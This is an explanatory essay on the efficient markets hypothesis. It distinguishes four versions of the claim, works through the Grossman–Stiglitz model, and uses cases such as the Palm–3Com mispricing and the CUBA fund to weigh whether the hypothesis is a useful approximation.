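# The Efficient Markets Hypothesis: False as a Strict Claim, Useful as a Rule of Thumb

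## What the efficient markets hypothesis claims

The efficient markets hypothesis is the claim that the prices of shares, bonds and other traded assets reflect all available information about them. It is one of the central ideas of financial economics, and part of the case for index funds, which buy every share in a market without trying to pick winners. Economists and investors use the name for several claims of very different strength, and evidence can refute one without refuting another. Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who did most to establish the hypothesis, wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991) that its extreme version is "surely false". In a later debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review, he still advised investors to behave as if markets were efficient.

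The idea rests on competition. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* that when traders learn an asset will be worth more than its current price, they try to buy it today and so bid the price up until it reflects the news. Suppose a company's shares trade at £40, and a rival offers £60 in cash for each share, payable in three months if the regulators approve. Traders put the chance of approval at 80 per cent and think the shares will fall back to £40 if the regulators refuse. A share is then worth, on average, 0.8 × £60 + 0.2 × £40 = £56. Anyone who can still buy at £40 expects to gain £16, so traders rush to buy, and owners hold out for more. At £50 the expected gain is still £6, so the buying continues. It stops near £56, where traders no longer expect to profit from knowing about the bid.

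The price stops a little short of £56 because buyers have to wait three months and may lose heavily. A *return* is the gain on an asset over some period, including dividends, as a percentage of the price paid. The *expected return* is the average gain the asset offers given what traders know now. If government bills pay a safe 1 per cent over the three months and traders want a further 1 per cent for bearing the risk of a refusal, they will pay £56 ÷ 1.02, or £54.90. A buyer at that price makes 9.3 per cent if the deal goes through and loses 27.1 per cent if it fails, which averages out at 2 per cent. The extra 1 per cent above the safe rate is a *risk premium*, the part of an expected return that compensates investors for bearing risk. An *abnormal return* is anything beyond what an asset should earn under a stated model of risk. If the price had stayed at £52, buyers could have expected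 a return of 7.7 per cent, of which 5.7 points would be abnormal.

Three months later the shares will be worth £60 or £40, and £54.90 will look wrong either way. Fama said in the Chicago debate that every price is wrong in hindsight. The hypothesis concerns what traders could have known when they set the price.

### Fama's definition and its three forms

In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He conceded that this statement was too general to test. A tester has to specify which information prices should reflect and what return is normal for the risk. Because the test relies on a model of normal returns, a failure may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama sorted the existing tests into three forms according to the information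 they considered, extending a distinction he credited to Harry Roberts.

Weak-form efficiency covers only past prices and returns. In the takeover example, a chart showing that the shares jumped 37 per cent yesterday would not help predict tomorrow's price. Semi-strong efficiency adds all other obviously public information, such as earnings announcements, stock splits and the terms of the bid, so someone who buys after reading the press release is too late. Strong-form efficiency extends to private information. The bidder's directors knew about the offer before they announced it, so in a strong-form efficient market the shares would have stood near £55 while the plan was still secret. The jump from £40 is evidence that the market was not strong-form efficient. Cochrane and Moskowitz note that Fama drew this conclusion in 1970 from the way prices rise when inside information comes out.

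Each form includes the information in the weaker ones and adds information that costs more to use. As Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* points out, past prices are almost free to observe, but prices can reflect all public information only if somebody does a great deal of analysis. In 1970, Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form. He described full efficiency as an extreme hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true.

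In a 1992 definition quoted in lecture slides by Franzoni (2026), Burton Malkiel calls a market efficient with respect to a piece of information if revealing it to everyone would leave prices unchanged. Broadcasting the terms of an announced takeover bid would not move the shares, but broadcasting the directors' secret plans a week earlier would have moved them by a third or more. A claim that a market is efficient must therefore specify the information it refers to. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a price that is unpredictable to someone with public daily data but partly predictable to a dealer who sees private orders arriving.

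"Efficient" here refers only to information, and confusing this with the word's everyday meaning causes trouble. An efficient market can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash from what was known, and it can exist alongside badly regulated banks. Cochrane once told a reporter that markets were pretty efficient and was quoted as calling them "self-regulating".

### Why price changes are hard to forecast

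If prices already reflect what traders know, only fresh news can move them much, and nobody can say in advance which way fresh news will point. Take the bid again, leaving out interest and the risk premium so that the shares stand at £56. In a month the regulators will publish a preliminary opinion. Traders think it equally likely to be favourable, which would lift the chance of approval to 95 per cent, or unfavourable, which would cut it to 65 per cent. The price will go to £59 or to £53. The average of those is £56, today's price, and this is no accident: if traders expected the price next month to average £57, they would buy now until it reached £57. In symbols,

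$$E[P_{t+1} \mid I_t] = P_t$$

where $P_t$ is the price now, $P_{t+1}$ the price one period later, $I_t$ the information available now, and $E$ the average over the possible outcomes. A quantity that behaves like this is a *martingale*: its best forecast, given present information, is its present value.

The economist Paul Samuelson proved the general result in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. He studied futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a commodity to be delivered later. If the futures price is always the best available forecast of what the commodity will cost on the delivery date, then changes in the futures price average zero and are uncorrelated with earlier changes. The reasoning is the same as for the bid, since a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. Samuelson assumed that traders anticipate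 properly and deduced how prices would then move, so his proof does not establish that real traders do so.

Shares need a small amendment, since investors hold them only if they offer a positive return. Samuelson went on to allow a constant average percentage gain, and Fama's version is more general still. Writing $r_{t+1}$ for the next period's return and $m_t$ for the normal return under some model of risk, the condition becomes

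$$E[r_{t+1} \mid I_t] = m_t$$

so that the expected abnormal return is zero. Over a day the amendment hardly matters. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, puts the average daily return on a share index at about 0.05 per cent, against a typical daily swing (the standard deviation, or *volatility*) of about 1 per cent. Over years the drift accumulates, which fits the argument of Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, that competitive prices should be close to martingales over short periods and need not be over long ones.

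Many popular accounts go further and describe efficient prices as a *random walk*, in which every change is independent of the past and comes from the same unchanging distribution. The martingale condition requires much less, because it restricts only the average of the next change. Leave out the drift and write the return, as Noguer i Alonso does, as

$$r_{t+1} = \sigma_t \, \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

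where $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is a surprise that averages zero and $\sigma_t$ is the current volatility, which traders can estimate beforehand. The direction of the next move is unforecastable and its size is not. Suppose the surprises follow a normal bell curve. With volatility at 1 per cent, a move of more than 2 per cent in either direction has a probability of about 5 per cent; with volatility at 3 per cent, the probability is about 50 per cent. The chance of a rise is one half in both cases. The takeover shares behave the same way on a small scale, since everyone knows that they will jump by £3 on the day of the regulators' opinion and nobody knows whether the jump will be up or down.

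In actual markets, large daily price changes tend to follow large daily price changes, but whether the price rises or falls appears random. Fama counted this pattern in 1970 as evidence against the random walk but not against efficiency. Vansteenberghe calls today's volatility an excellent predictor of tomorrow's. Someone who forecasts a turbulent week may well be right, but the forecast gives them no reason to buy the share rather than sell it.

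The martingale condition is in turn stricter than a lack of correlation between successive price changes. Fama gave an example in which each change is either +1 or −1, and every third change is the product of the two before it. Any two changes are uncorrelated, so a test that compared them in pairs would miss the pattern, but a trader who knew the first two changes in a group of three could predict the third with certainty.

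### Four claims under one name

Much of the evidence for these ideas came before a rigorous theory. Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician, proposed in 1900 that a speculator's expected profit should be zero, but economists ignored him for about sixty years. Alfred Cowles found in the 1930s and 1940s that professional investors generally failed to beat the market, and the statistician Maurice Kendall reported in 1953 that British share prices seemed to wander at random. Samuelson later supplied a rigorous theory, and Fama's 1970 review combined it with the evidence. Delcey, in *Efficient Market Hypothesis, Eugene Fama and Paul Samuelson*, traces a lasting confusion to those years, when researchers used the same name for the claim that price changes are nearly random and the claim that prices reflect economic fundamentals, without settling how the two are related. Once costs are also considered,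 there are four claims to distinguish.

The *strict claim* is that prices always fully reflect all available information, with no allowance for the cost of gathering information or trading on it. Suppose a patient reading of several hundred pages of old competition rulings would show that the chance of approval is 85 per cent instead of 80. Because the rulings are public, the strict claim implies that the shares already trade at £55.88. Fama called this version false because it requires information and trading to cost nothing, and they don't. He kept it as a benchmark because it spared him from deciding what a reasonable cost would be.

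The *cost-adjusted claim* is that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost as much as it earns. Fama credits this version to Michael Jensen (1978) and considers it the more sensible one economically. Reading the rulings would be worth 98p a share to a trader. If the lawyers' time and the dealing costs come to £1.20 a share, no trader has reason to read them, and the price stays at £54.90. The market is then efficient in Jensen's sense, even though the price doesn't reflect everything in the public record. If the costs are only 30p a share, a price that stays at £54.90 counts against the claim.

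The *no-easy-profit claim* is that investors without special information or skill should not expect to beat the market after accounting for costs and risk. Someone who reads about the bid in the evening paper and buys at £54.90 earns the ordinary 2 per cent on average, which is fair compensation for the risk. The claim allows for exceptions among the best-informed or most skilled investors. In an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that a very small fraction of professional investors show signs of having information that prices do not yet contain, but he considers the market efficient for the general public.

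The *right-price claim* is that an asset's price is close to the value justified by its future payments and their risk. Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist and Fama's colleague at Chicago, has long distinguished this from the claim that the market is hard to beat. Knowledge at Wharton reported that he calls the first idea "The Price Is Right" and the second "No Free Lunch", and that he accepts the second as largely true. In the Chicago debate, he and Fama agreed almost completely that investors should assume the market is very hard to beat. Thaler rejects the inference that prices are therefore correct. He said that unpredictable does not mean rational, and gave the example of his two-year-old granddaughter, whose next direction of running no rational model could predict.

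His best example is a closed-end fund, a company that owns a portfolio of securities and whose own shares trade at whatever price buyers will pay. The fund's ticker symbol was CUBA, but it held no Cuban securities, only investments such as cruise lines and Mexican companies. For years its shares sold for 10 to 15 per cent less than the assets behind them. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, they jumped to a premium of 70 per cent, so investors were paying 170 dollars for 100 dollars' worth of assets whose value had not changed. Fama did not defend the price, but replied that this was an anecdote and not systematic evidence.

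The uneventful years of the discount separate the two claims more clearly than the spike does, because a bold trader might have made money during the spike by betting against the premium. Suppose the shares always sell at 88 per cent of the value of the assets. The price is plainly wrong, so the right-price claim fails. The no-easy-profit claim survives, because when the assets gain 5 per cent the shares also gain 5 per cent, and anyone who buys at a discount must later sell at the same discount. The buyer's only advantage is a slightly higher dividend yield, 3.4 per cent compared with 3 per cent on the assets themselves, and the fund's fees may cancel that out.

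A whole market could be wrong in a similar way. Fama's 1991 review describes models by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers in which prices swing far from justified value and return so slowly that short-run returns look random. Such an error would offer a trader little. If, for example, the market were 20 per cent too high and half of the excess disappeared over three years, the correction would take about 0.3 per cent off the price in the first month. Vansteenberghe's daily figures imply a normal upward drift of about 1 per cent a month and random swings of between 4 and 5 per cent. The overpriced market would therefore still rise on average, and even an investor who knew the exact size of the error could easily lose by selling.

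A trader can also make a fortune from prices that are right by any ordinary standard. Few people would call a share mispriced if it sold for £54.90 and its true value was £54.95. But Cochrane and Moskowitz remark that a riskless gain of a tenth of a per cent, about the size of that gap, is worth billions to a trader who can borrow enough to exploit it.

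## Why the strict claim cannot be exactly true

If share prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, research would earn nothing. Investment firms would close their research departments, and no one would be left to bring new information into prices. Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, models this contradiction and derives how far prices must fall short of reflecting all information.

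### A market where research costs money

The model has a safe asset and a risky one, which can be thought of as a share. At the end of the period the share pays

$$u = \theta + \varepsilon$$

A trader who spends an amount $c$ on research learns $\theta$ exactly. Nobody can learn $\varepsilon$ in advance. All traders start out alike and dislike risk equally, to a degree measured by a number $a$, and each decides whether to pay for the research. Those who pay then buy

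$$X = \frac{\theta - RP}{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

shares, where $P$ is the price, $R$ is what one unit of money grows to in the safe asset, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the part nobody can know. They buy more when the research promises a larger profit, and less when the remaining risk is greater or they mind it more.

Traders who have not paid see only the price, but they can learn something from it. Good research findings lead to buying, and buying raises the price, so a high price hints at good news. It is only a hint because the number of shares on offer, $x$, also varies at random, as it would if some holders had to sell to buy a house or settle an estate. A high price may mean that the research is favourable or that few people happen to be selling. If a fraction $\lambda$ of traders have paid, watching the price is equivalent to seeing

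$$w = \theta - \frac{a\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\lambda}\,(x - \bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average supply. This is the research finding blurred by the accidents of supply, and the blur shrinks as more traders pay.

Now suppose that supply never varied. Traders could then infer the research findings from the price alone. Each trader who had paid for the research would see that the same information was available for free, and would stop paying. Once everybody had stopped, the price would no longer reflect any research, and any trader who bought some would have a large advantage over the rest. So as long as the research costs little enough to be worth buying when no one else has it, the market has no equilibrium.

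Random supply creates one. Traders go on switching between paying and not paying until both groups do equally well after costs. The model assumes bell-curve uncertainty and a degree of risk aversion that does not change with wealth, and under those assumptions the most a trader would pay to know the research as well as the price is

$$\frac{1}{2a}\,\ln\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid P)}{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid \theta)}$$

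The numerator is the variance of the payoff for someone who knows only the price, and the denominator is the variance for someone who has done the research. Setting this value equal to the cost $c$, counted in end-of-period money, gives the equilibrium condition:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid P)}{\operatorname{Var}(u \mid \theta)} = e^{2ac}$$

If $ac = 0.02$, the price leaves about 4 per cent more variance unexplained than the research does, since $e^{0.04}$ is 1.041. For a trader with £1 million and fairly ordinary risk aversion ($a$ equal to 3 divided by wealth), this corresponds to research costing about £6,700. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard deviation of £3 and $\varepsilon$ one of £4, so a trader who knew nothing would have a typical forecasting error of £5. Research cuts the error to £4.00, and reading the price cuts it to £4.08 for free. The price reveals about 93 per cent of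 what the research contains, and researchers recover their costs through the remaining 8p advantage in typical error.

The same example with other research costs gives these results:

| Cost of research | $ac$ | Extra variance left by the price | Share of the research in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3,300 | 0.01 | 2% | 96% |
| £6,700 | 0.02 | 4% | 93% |
| £33,000 | 0.10 | 22% | 61% |
| £67,000 | 0.20 | 49% | 13% |
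| £74,400 or more | 0.223 or more | 56% | none, because nobody pays |

The price becomes more informative as the cost of research falls, but only until every trader has bought the research, which happens while the cost is still above zero. The condition then no longer applies, because it requires some traders who buy the research and some who do not. With everyone informed, all traders hold the same beliefs and have little reason to trade with one another.

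A fall in random supply reduces the number of researchers but leaves the price exactly as informative as before, because the amount of randomness does not appear in the equilibrium condition. With less random supply to mask the researchers' trades, the price at first reveals more of what they know, and some of them drop out until it is only as informative as it was. If the typical swing in supply halves, so does the fraction of traders who pay for research. Grossman and Stiglitz show that trade dwindles along with the researchers, so a market with almost no random supply would close. Opening more markets can have a similar effect, because a futures or options price gives traders who have not paid for the research another way to infer it.

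The proofs cover only the special case of identical traders and normally distributed uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect real prices to follow $e^{2ac}$ exactly. The argument against fully informative prices requires only that research is costly and that people do it for the trading profit. Enthusiasts who study companies for fun could supply some information unpaid, but probably not enough for prices to reflect *all* available information.

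Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine market efficiency, "not destroy it", and their condition is a precise form of the cost-adjusted claim. If reading the old competition rulings in the takeover example costs the equivalent of 30p a share, traders will bid the price up to about £55.58, leaving 30p below the full £55.88 to pay those who read the rulings. Grossman and Stiglitz complained that earlier theorists, including Fama, had seen that free information was sufficient for fully efficient prices but had missed that it was also necessary. By 1991 Fama had accepted the point and cited them for it. Brown (2009), in *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, observes that few economists believe the hypothesis is literally true.

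### Hiring someone else to do the research

Most investors never face the choice in this model, because they can pay a fund manager to do the research for them. One manager's findings can serve thousands of clients, which ought to make research cheap and prices very accurate, but many managers charge for expertise they do not have. *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2018) adds this problem to the Grossman–Stiglitz market. Managers decide whether to pay for research, and investors decide whether to pay to find and vet a manager who has done it.

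A client's cost of being informed is now the manager's fee plus the search cost, which together replace $c$ in the equilibrium condition. Client and manager bargain over the gain and split it equally, so in equilibrium the fee equals the search cost. With a fee of 1 per cent of the money invested and the same risk aversion as before, someone who knows only the price faces a standard deviation about 6 per cent larger than an informed manager's, or about 13 per cent more variance. The 6 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement, since it follows from the assumed fee and risk aversion. A fee of half a per cent would halve the 6 per cent figure.

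When savers share the cost of research, prices can become more efficient even if the research gets no cheaper. Suppose a research department costs 20 million dollars. No saver with 100,000 dollars would pay for it alone, but 20,000 such savers could cover it by paying 1,000 dollars each. If good managers become easier to find, more clients gather around fewer managers, fees fall, and prices move towards full efficiency. Prices cannot become fully efficient, because if some public sign, such as a fund's size, identified the informed managers perfectly, nobody would pay to vet them, and managers would lose their reason to do the research.

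With the figures above, the model also implies that searching for a good manager is worthwhile only if the search costs less than about 1 per cent of the money at stake. That limit is a million dollars for a pension fund with 100 million, and a hundred dollars for a saver with 10,000. So the no-easy-profit claim can hold for the saver even if the pension fund finds managers worth their fees in the same market. Pedersen also works for AQR Capital Management, which sells active management, so the theory suits his employer, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

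### Palm and 3Com

In both models, prices are slightly wrong because information is expensive to gather, but in March 2000 a price was very wrong even though the relevant information was in the newspapers. 3Com, a profitable maker of computer network equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for every 3Com share. Buying a 3Com share therefore meant buying about 1.525 Palm shares plus a stake in the rest of 3Com, which included more than 10 dollars a share in cash and securities.

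Palm closed that day at 95.06 dollars, so 3Com should have closed at 145 dollars or more. It closed at 81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003) calculate in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at minus 63 dollars a share, or minus 22 billion dollars in total. Investors could see the error without a theory of what either company was worth, because shareholders can never lose more than they paid, so a share's value cannot fall below zero. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the mispricing the next day. The implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days, until the tax authorities approved the plan in May.

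The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. But there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow. 3Com held 95 per cent of Palm's shares and could not legally lend them out. Small investors held many of the others, in accounts whose shares reach the lending market slowly, and the institutions that held the rest had generally agreed not to lend at first. Short sales equalled 19 per cent of the public shares at the first monthly count, 45 per cent a month later, and 148 per cent by July. The total can pass 100 per cent because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again. The gap closed as the borrowed shares came onto the market.

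Option prices show how little profit the gap offered in practice. Options are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and a trader can combine them to bet against the share without borrowing it. On 17 March Palm traded at 55.25 dollars, but someone who bet against it with options expiring in November was in effect selling at 39.12. When Lamont and Thaler valued Palm from six-month options instead of the share price, the implied value of the rest of 3Com was 1.56 dollars a share instead of minus 16.26. Lamont found a few moments when the trade was still profitable and made money on them, but he and Thaler suspect that orders of a few million dollars would have eliminated the opportunity.

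So the right-price claim failed, but the no-easy-profit claim held almost entirely. The cost-adjusted claim also held, since acting on the information included paying the cost of short selling. Lamont and Thaler call this "market efficiency with very wrong prices".

Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the prices were not wrong. The owner of a public Palm share could lend it for a fee, at an annual rate of about 25 per cent in April and 50 per cent after early May, but the Palm shares inside 3Com earned no fee. If the fees expected over a year account for 28 dollars of a public share's 100-dollar price, a share inside 3Com is worth 72 dollars. The spinoff might also have fallen through, because 3Com's board had kept the right to cancel it. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford collected 84 similar cases, and in 30 per cent of them the prices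 never converged. After allowing for the fees and the uncertainty, Cherkes and colleagues find that the rest of 3Com always had a positive value.

This explains why professionals left the gap open better than it explains why anybody paid 95 dollars for Palm. Every short sale needs a buyer, and however many times people lend a share on, the last buyer owns it and earns no lending fee. Such owners held as much as 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Palm. Cherkes and colleagues acknowledge that these owners remain the one puzzle, and suggest they may have doubted that 3Com would go through with its plan. But on 17 March the owners could have used options to get the same exposure to Palm until November for 23 per cent less, and the options would have paid out whether or not the plan went ahead. Lamont and Thaler guess that the owners were ignorant of the options market, which fits their behaviour better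 than doubt about the plan does.

### Being right too early

Traders who bet against Palm could expect the two prices to meet within the year, but traders in the closed-end fund with the ticker CUBA had no such date. The mispricing was just as easy to see, because the fund's assets had market prices. The fund had traded for years at a discount of 10 to 15 per cent to those assets, then jumped to a 70 per cent premium. In the Chicago Booth Review debate, Thaler said the premium took about a year to disappear. Fama called it "a one-day bubble", arguing that most of the jump reversed quickly, but Thaler disagreed.

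A trader could have sold the fund's shares short and bought the cruise lines and Mexican companies it owned. That would have protected the trader against news about those companies, but not against other investors becoming even keener on the fund. Economists call this *noise-trader risk*. It is one of several *limits to arbitrage*, the costs and risks that stop traders from correcting a price they believe is wrong. Traders may also misjudge the value, or judge it correctly and have bad luck, and they have to pay for borrowing and trading.

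Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) describes how such risks become worse when traders use other people's money, as most professionals do. Suppose the assets behind each share of a closed-end fund are worth 100 dollars throughout, and the shares sell for 130. A manager with 10 million dollars of clients' money sells 150,000 shares short, for 19.5 million dollars. Enthusiastic buyers then push the price to 170. The manager has lost 40 dollars a share, or 6 million dollars, and has 4 million left. The broker requires capital equal to 30 per cent of the position, which would now cost 25.5 million dollars to buy back, so the manager needs 7.65 million. The clients have lost 60 per cent of their money and want the rest returned. The broker closes the position at 170, which makes the loss final. A year later the shares are back at 100, and the original bet would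 have made 4.5 million dollars.

The manager was right about the value throughout, and the bet was most attractive on the day it closed, when the potential gain on each share sold short was 70 dollars instead of the original 30. But the clients could see only the results, which look the same whether a wrong price is getting worse or the manager is bad. In Franzoni's summary, capital leaves the best opportunities at the worst times. A manager who has to buy back 150,000 shares also pushes the price up further, which hurts everyone else who has made the same bet. Managers who foresee all this bet less from the start, so the error can grow larger before anyone bets against it.

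Zoom Technologies combined most of these obstacles. It was a small company that had once made mobile-phone components in China and had published no accounts since 2015. It had nothing to do with Zoom Video Communications, the video-call company, but its ticker was ZOOM and the video company's was ZM. Its shares began to climb steadily in late February 2020, as the pandemic spread, and reached about 20 dollars in the third week of March. The US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading on 26 March, citing the lack of information about the company and confusion between the two names. The shares later fell to 70 cents.

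Nobody surveyed the buyers, so the evidence that they made a mistake is the company's name and the timing. Some of them probably knew what they were buying and hoped to sell it to somebody who didn't. The columnist Matt Levine compared the company to a dormant shell whose only asset was its ticker symbol, and that asset could bring in money as long as confused buyers kept arriving. This may explain why a clear-headed speculator would buy at 10 dollars, but it does not bring the price any closer to the value of the company's future payments to its shareholders.

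The worst of the mispricing lasted a week or two, and correcting it by short selling would have been difficult and risky. Lamont and Thaler note that shares in small, rarely traded companies owned mainly by the public are among the hardest to borrow. Someone who managed to sell short at 5 dollars would have seen the price quadruple and lost three times the original proceeds. During the suspension, nobody could buy shares on the exchange to close a position.

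### Anecdotes or evidence

Fama does not defend any of these prices. When Thaler brought up Palm in the Chicago Booth Review debate, Fama objected that the rest of a company can be unprofitable, and Thaler answered that the rest of 3Com was the only profitable part. Fama then replied, as he had about CUBA, that such cases are anecdotes. He called them "curiosity items rather than evidence" and said he gives more weight to even small patterns across thousands of shares. Nobody can judge how accurate prices are in general from only the strangest ones.

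Thaler answered that these are the few cases in which anyone can compare a price with the true value. Nobody knows the true value of an ordinary company, so nobody could detect an error of 30 per cent in its price. He and Fama had argued earlier over whether Palm was one of many mispricings, most of them unseen, or an isolated case, and Thaler conceded that neither of them could prove his answer. Fama's counter-example was betting on horse races, where the result soon shows whether the odds were right, and the odds usually predict well. Thaler agreed, except that outsiders win less often than their odds imply. A horse at a hundred to one wins about one race in 400.

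Palm is a little more than an anecdote, because Lamont and Thaler looked for every similar case. They found 18 American companies between 1996 and 2000 that sold a small part of a subsidiary and announced plans to give the rest to their shareholders. In six of these cases, the parent was at some point clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary. All six subsidiaries were technology companies. Five of the six errors lasted at least two months, and in one case the parent's share price implied a negative value for the rest of its business for at least 133 trading days. Lamont and Thaler warn against treating one in three as a general rate of error. Companies may prefer to sell part of a subsidiary when investors are overpaying for it, and these were boom years for technology shares. But their test catches only errors large enough to push the implied value below zero, so the other 12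 companies could still have been badly mispriced.

There is a good argument that pricing errors are more common than the known cases suggest. An error is easiest to correct when everyone can see it, yet traders could not correct the prices of Palm and 3Com even though they knew to the nearest dollar how the two should relate. They have even less reason to risk their money when the true value is a matter of opinion. But the errors at Palm and the other subsidiaries also required an acute shortage of shares to borrow, which is rare. Cherkes and colleagues cite D'Avolio's finding that in 2000 fewer than 1 per cent of the shares on loan were so scarce that the borrowing fee exceeded the safe rate of interest. Shares of large companies are usually cheap to borrow, so an error as plain as Palm's would be much harder to sustain in their prices. An error that nobody could demonstrate might last for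 years, and none of these cases can show how common such errors are.

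## What makes a false hypothesis a good approximation

Fama can accept the argument of Grossman and Stiglitz, and even occasional cases like Palm, because he treats the efficient markets hypothesis as a model. He said in the Chicago Booth Review debate that no model is completely true, and that the question is "for what purposes are they a good approximation?" His answer was almost every purpose. In 1991 he had left readers to judge this for themselves, using the standard that the strict claim is close enough wherever prices are wrong by no more than the cost of gathering information and trading on it.

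That standard suits a trader, but other people use prices too. Thaler recalled business students who dropped out after a year during the internet boom, hoping to make a billion, and most of them failed. If internet shares were overpriced, the high prices had led these students and a good deal of capital into the wrong industry. Fama replied that this was a misallocation in hindsight, but not necessarily given what people knew at the time. Thaler also cited the economist Fischer Black, who called a market efficient if its prices were within a factor of two of value. Fama answered that Black "said lots of crazy things". By Black's definition, a share worth £50 could sell for £100 in an efficient market. An error that large might matter little to a saver but a lot to a company planning a factory.

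### Judging a theory by its predictions

Economists who defend false assumptions usually draw on Milton Friedman's essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, and not separately by how realistic its assumptions are. His main example was the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, ½*gt*². Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and whether that is close enough to zero depends on what is falling. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there. The ball should pass 20,000 feet after 25 seconds at 800 feet per second according to the formula, but air resistance would noticeably slow a real ball long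 before then.

Friedman concluded that the hypothesis includes a statement of where the formula works and how large its errors are elsewhere. He gave two standards for judging whether an error is too large: the accuracy of a rival theory and the extra cost of using a more accurate one.

The strict claim assumes that information and trading cost nothing, much as the law of falling bodies assumes a vacuum. Someone who buys an index fund and keeps it for thirty years can ignore the cost of trading, but someone who wanted to sell Palm short in May 2000, at a borrowing fee of 50 per cent a year, could not. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki suggests reading many such assumptions as claims that some factor is negligible for a particular purpose, which economists can then check. Mäki also rejects the suggestion, made in places in Friedman's essay, that unrealistic assumptions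 are a merit. If they were, physicists could improve their theory by assuming infinite air pressure instead of a vacuum, and economists could improve theirs by assuming that businesses try to maximise their losses.

Friedman's defence works only if somebody has checked the predictions. In *Testability and Approximation* (1963), Herbert Simon objected that nobody had done so for Friedman's favourite example, the claim that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximise their profits. No one had observed whether firms' actual prices and output were the most profitable ones, and an outside observer would be no better than the firms at working out which those were. The right-price claim is open to the same objection, since nobody can compare the price of an ordinary share with its true value. The no-easy-profit claim is easier to check because investors' results are on record.

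A hypothesis with a good record may still fail in cases where it hasn't been tested. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with a used car in *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). A buyer who only wants a car that drives well still has reason to have a mechanic open the bonnet, because a test drive samples only a little of the driving the car will have to do, and the mechanic can learn something about the rest. Hausman thinks the mechanic is most useful when the car has broken down or the owner wants to use it in new conditions.

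We can judge whether the hypothesis is a good approximation for a particular market by checking whether the traders who correct prices have the capital, patience and borrowable shares they need. In Palm's case they lacked shares to borrow, and anyone who checked could have known that the usual correction would not happen. The long record of professional investors failing to beat the market tests the hypothesis as a guide for people choosing investments, but it tests very little of what a government would rely on when judging whether house prices justify more building.

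### What "useful" means

People who call the hypothesis useful may mean that it is accurate enough, that it is easy to apply, or that it protects them from their own overconfidence. An investor who accepts it can buy an index fund in an afternoon without forming an opinion about any company. The time and effort saved would have some value even if a great deal of research could earn slightly higher returns.

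Trusting market prices protects investors from overconfidence even when those prices are inaccurate, as long as the investors' own valuations are worse. Fama told Walker that Friedman never believed markets were efficient and thought he could beat them, though Fama saw no evidence that he did. When Walker suggested that Friedman had placed himself among the few who can, Fama replied that everybody does. Fama also said in the Chicago debate that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, when asked how people should invest, more or less recommended index funds. Kahneman favored them because people make mistakes, whereas Fama favors them because prices already contain most of what people might know. The success of index funds is therefore poor evidence for which explanation is right.

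All three meanings fit into a single test. A false claim is useful for a decision when acting on it leads to a result not much worse than the best available alternative would. "Available" rules out a comparison with someone who knows every true value. The comparison must also account for the research and fees the alternative requires, and for the mistakes people make when they trust their own judgement.

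### A market that is 20 per cent too high

Suppose a share index stands at 120 when its true value is 100, and a tenth of the gap closes each year. If the value stays the same, the index falls to 118 in the first year, a loss of 1.7 per cent. Half the gap is still there after six and a half years.

Suppose also that fairly priced shares would return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 16 per cent. An investor who knows about the overpricing expects 3.3 points instead of 5, so betting against the market would still lose money on average. If returns follow a bell curve, the chance that shares beat the safe asset in the coming year is 58 per cent instead of 62.

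A textbook rule for dividing savings between shares and a safe asset puts this fraction in shares:

$$w = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return above the safe rate, $\sigma$ is the volatility, and $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With $\gamma$ equal to 3, an investor who thinks the market fairly priced puts 65 per cent of their savings in shares, and one who knows about the error puts in 43 per cent. The cost of not knowing, expressed as a sure loss of return each year, is

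$$\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\gamma\,\sigma^2} = \frac{0.0167^2}{2 \times 3 \times 0.16^2} \approx 0.0018$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mistake in the expected return. That is 0.18 per cent a year, or £18 for someone with £10,000. Nobody can buy much research for £18. For a pension fund with £100 million the figure is £180,000, which would pay for an analyst or two, if they could find the error.

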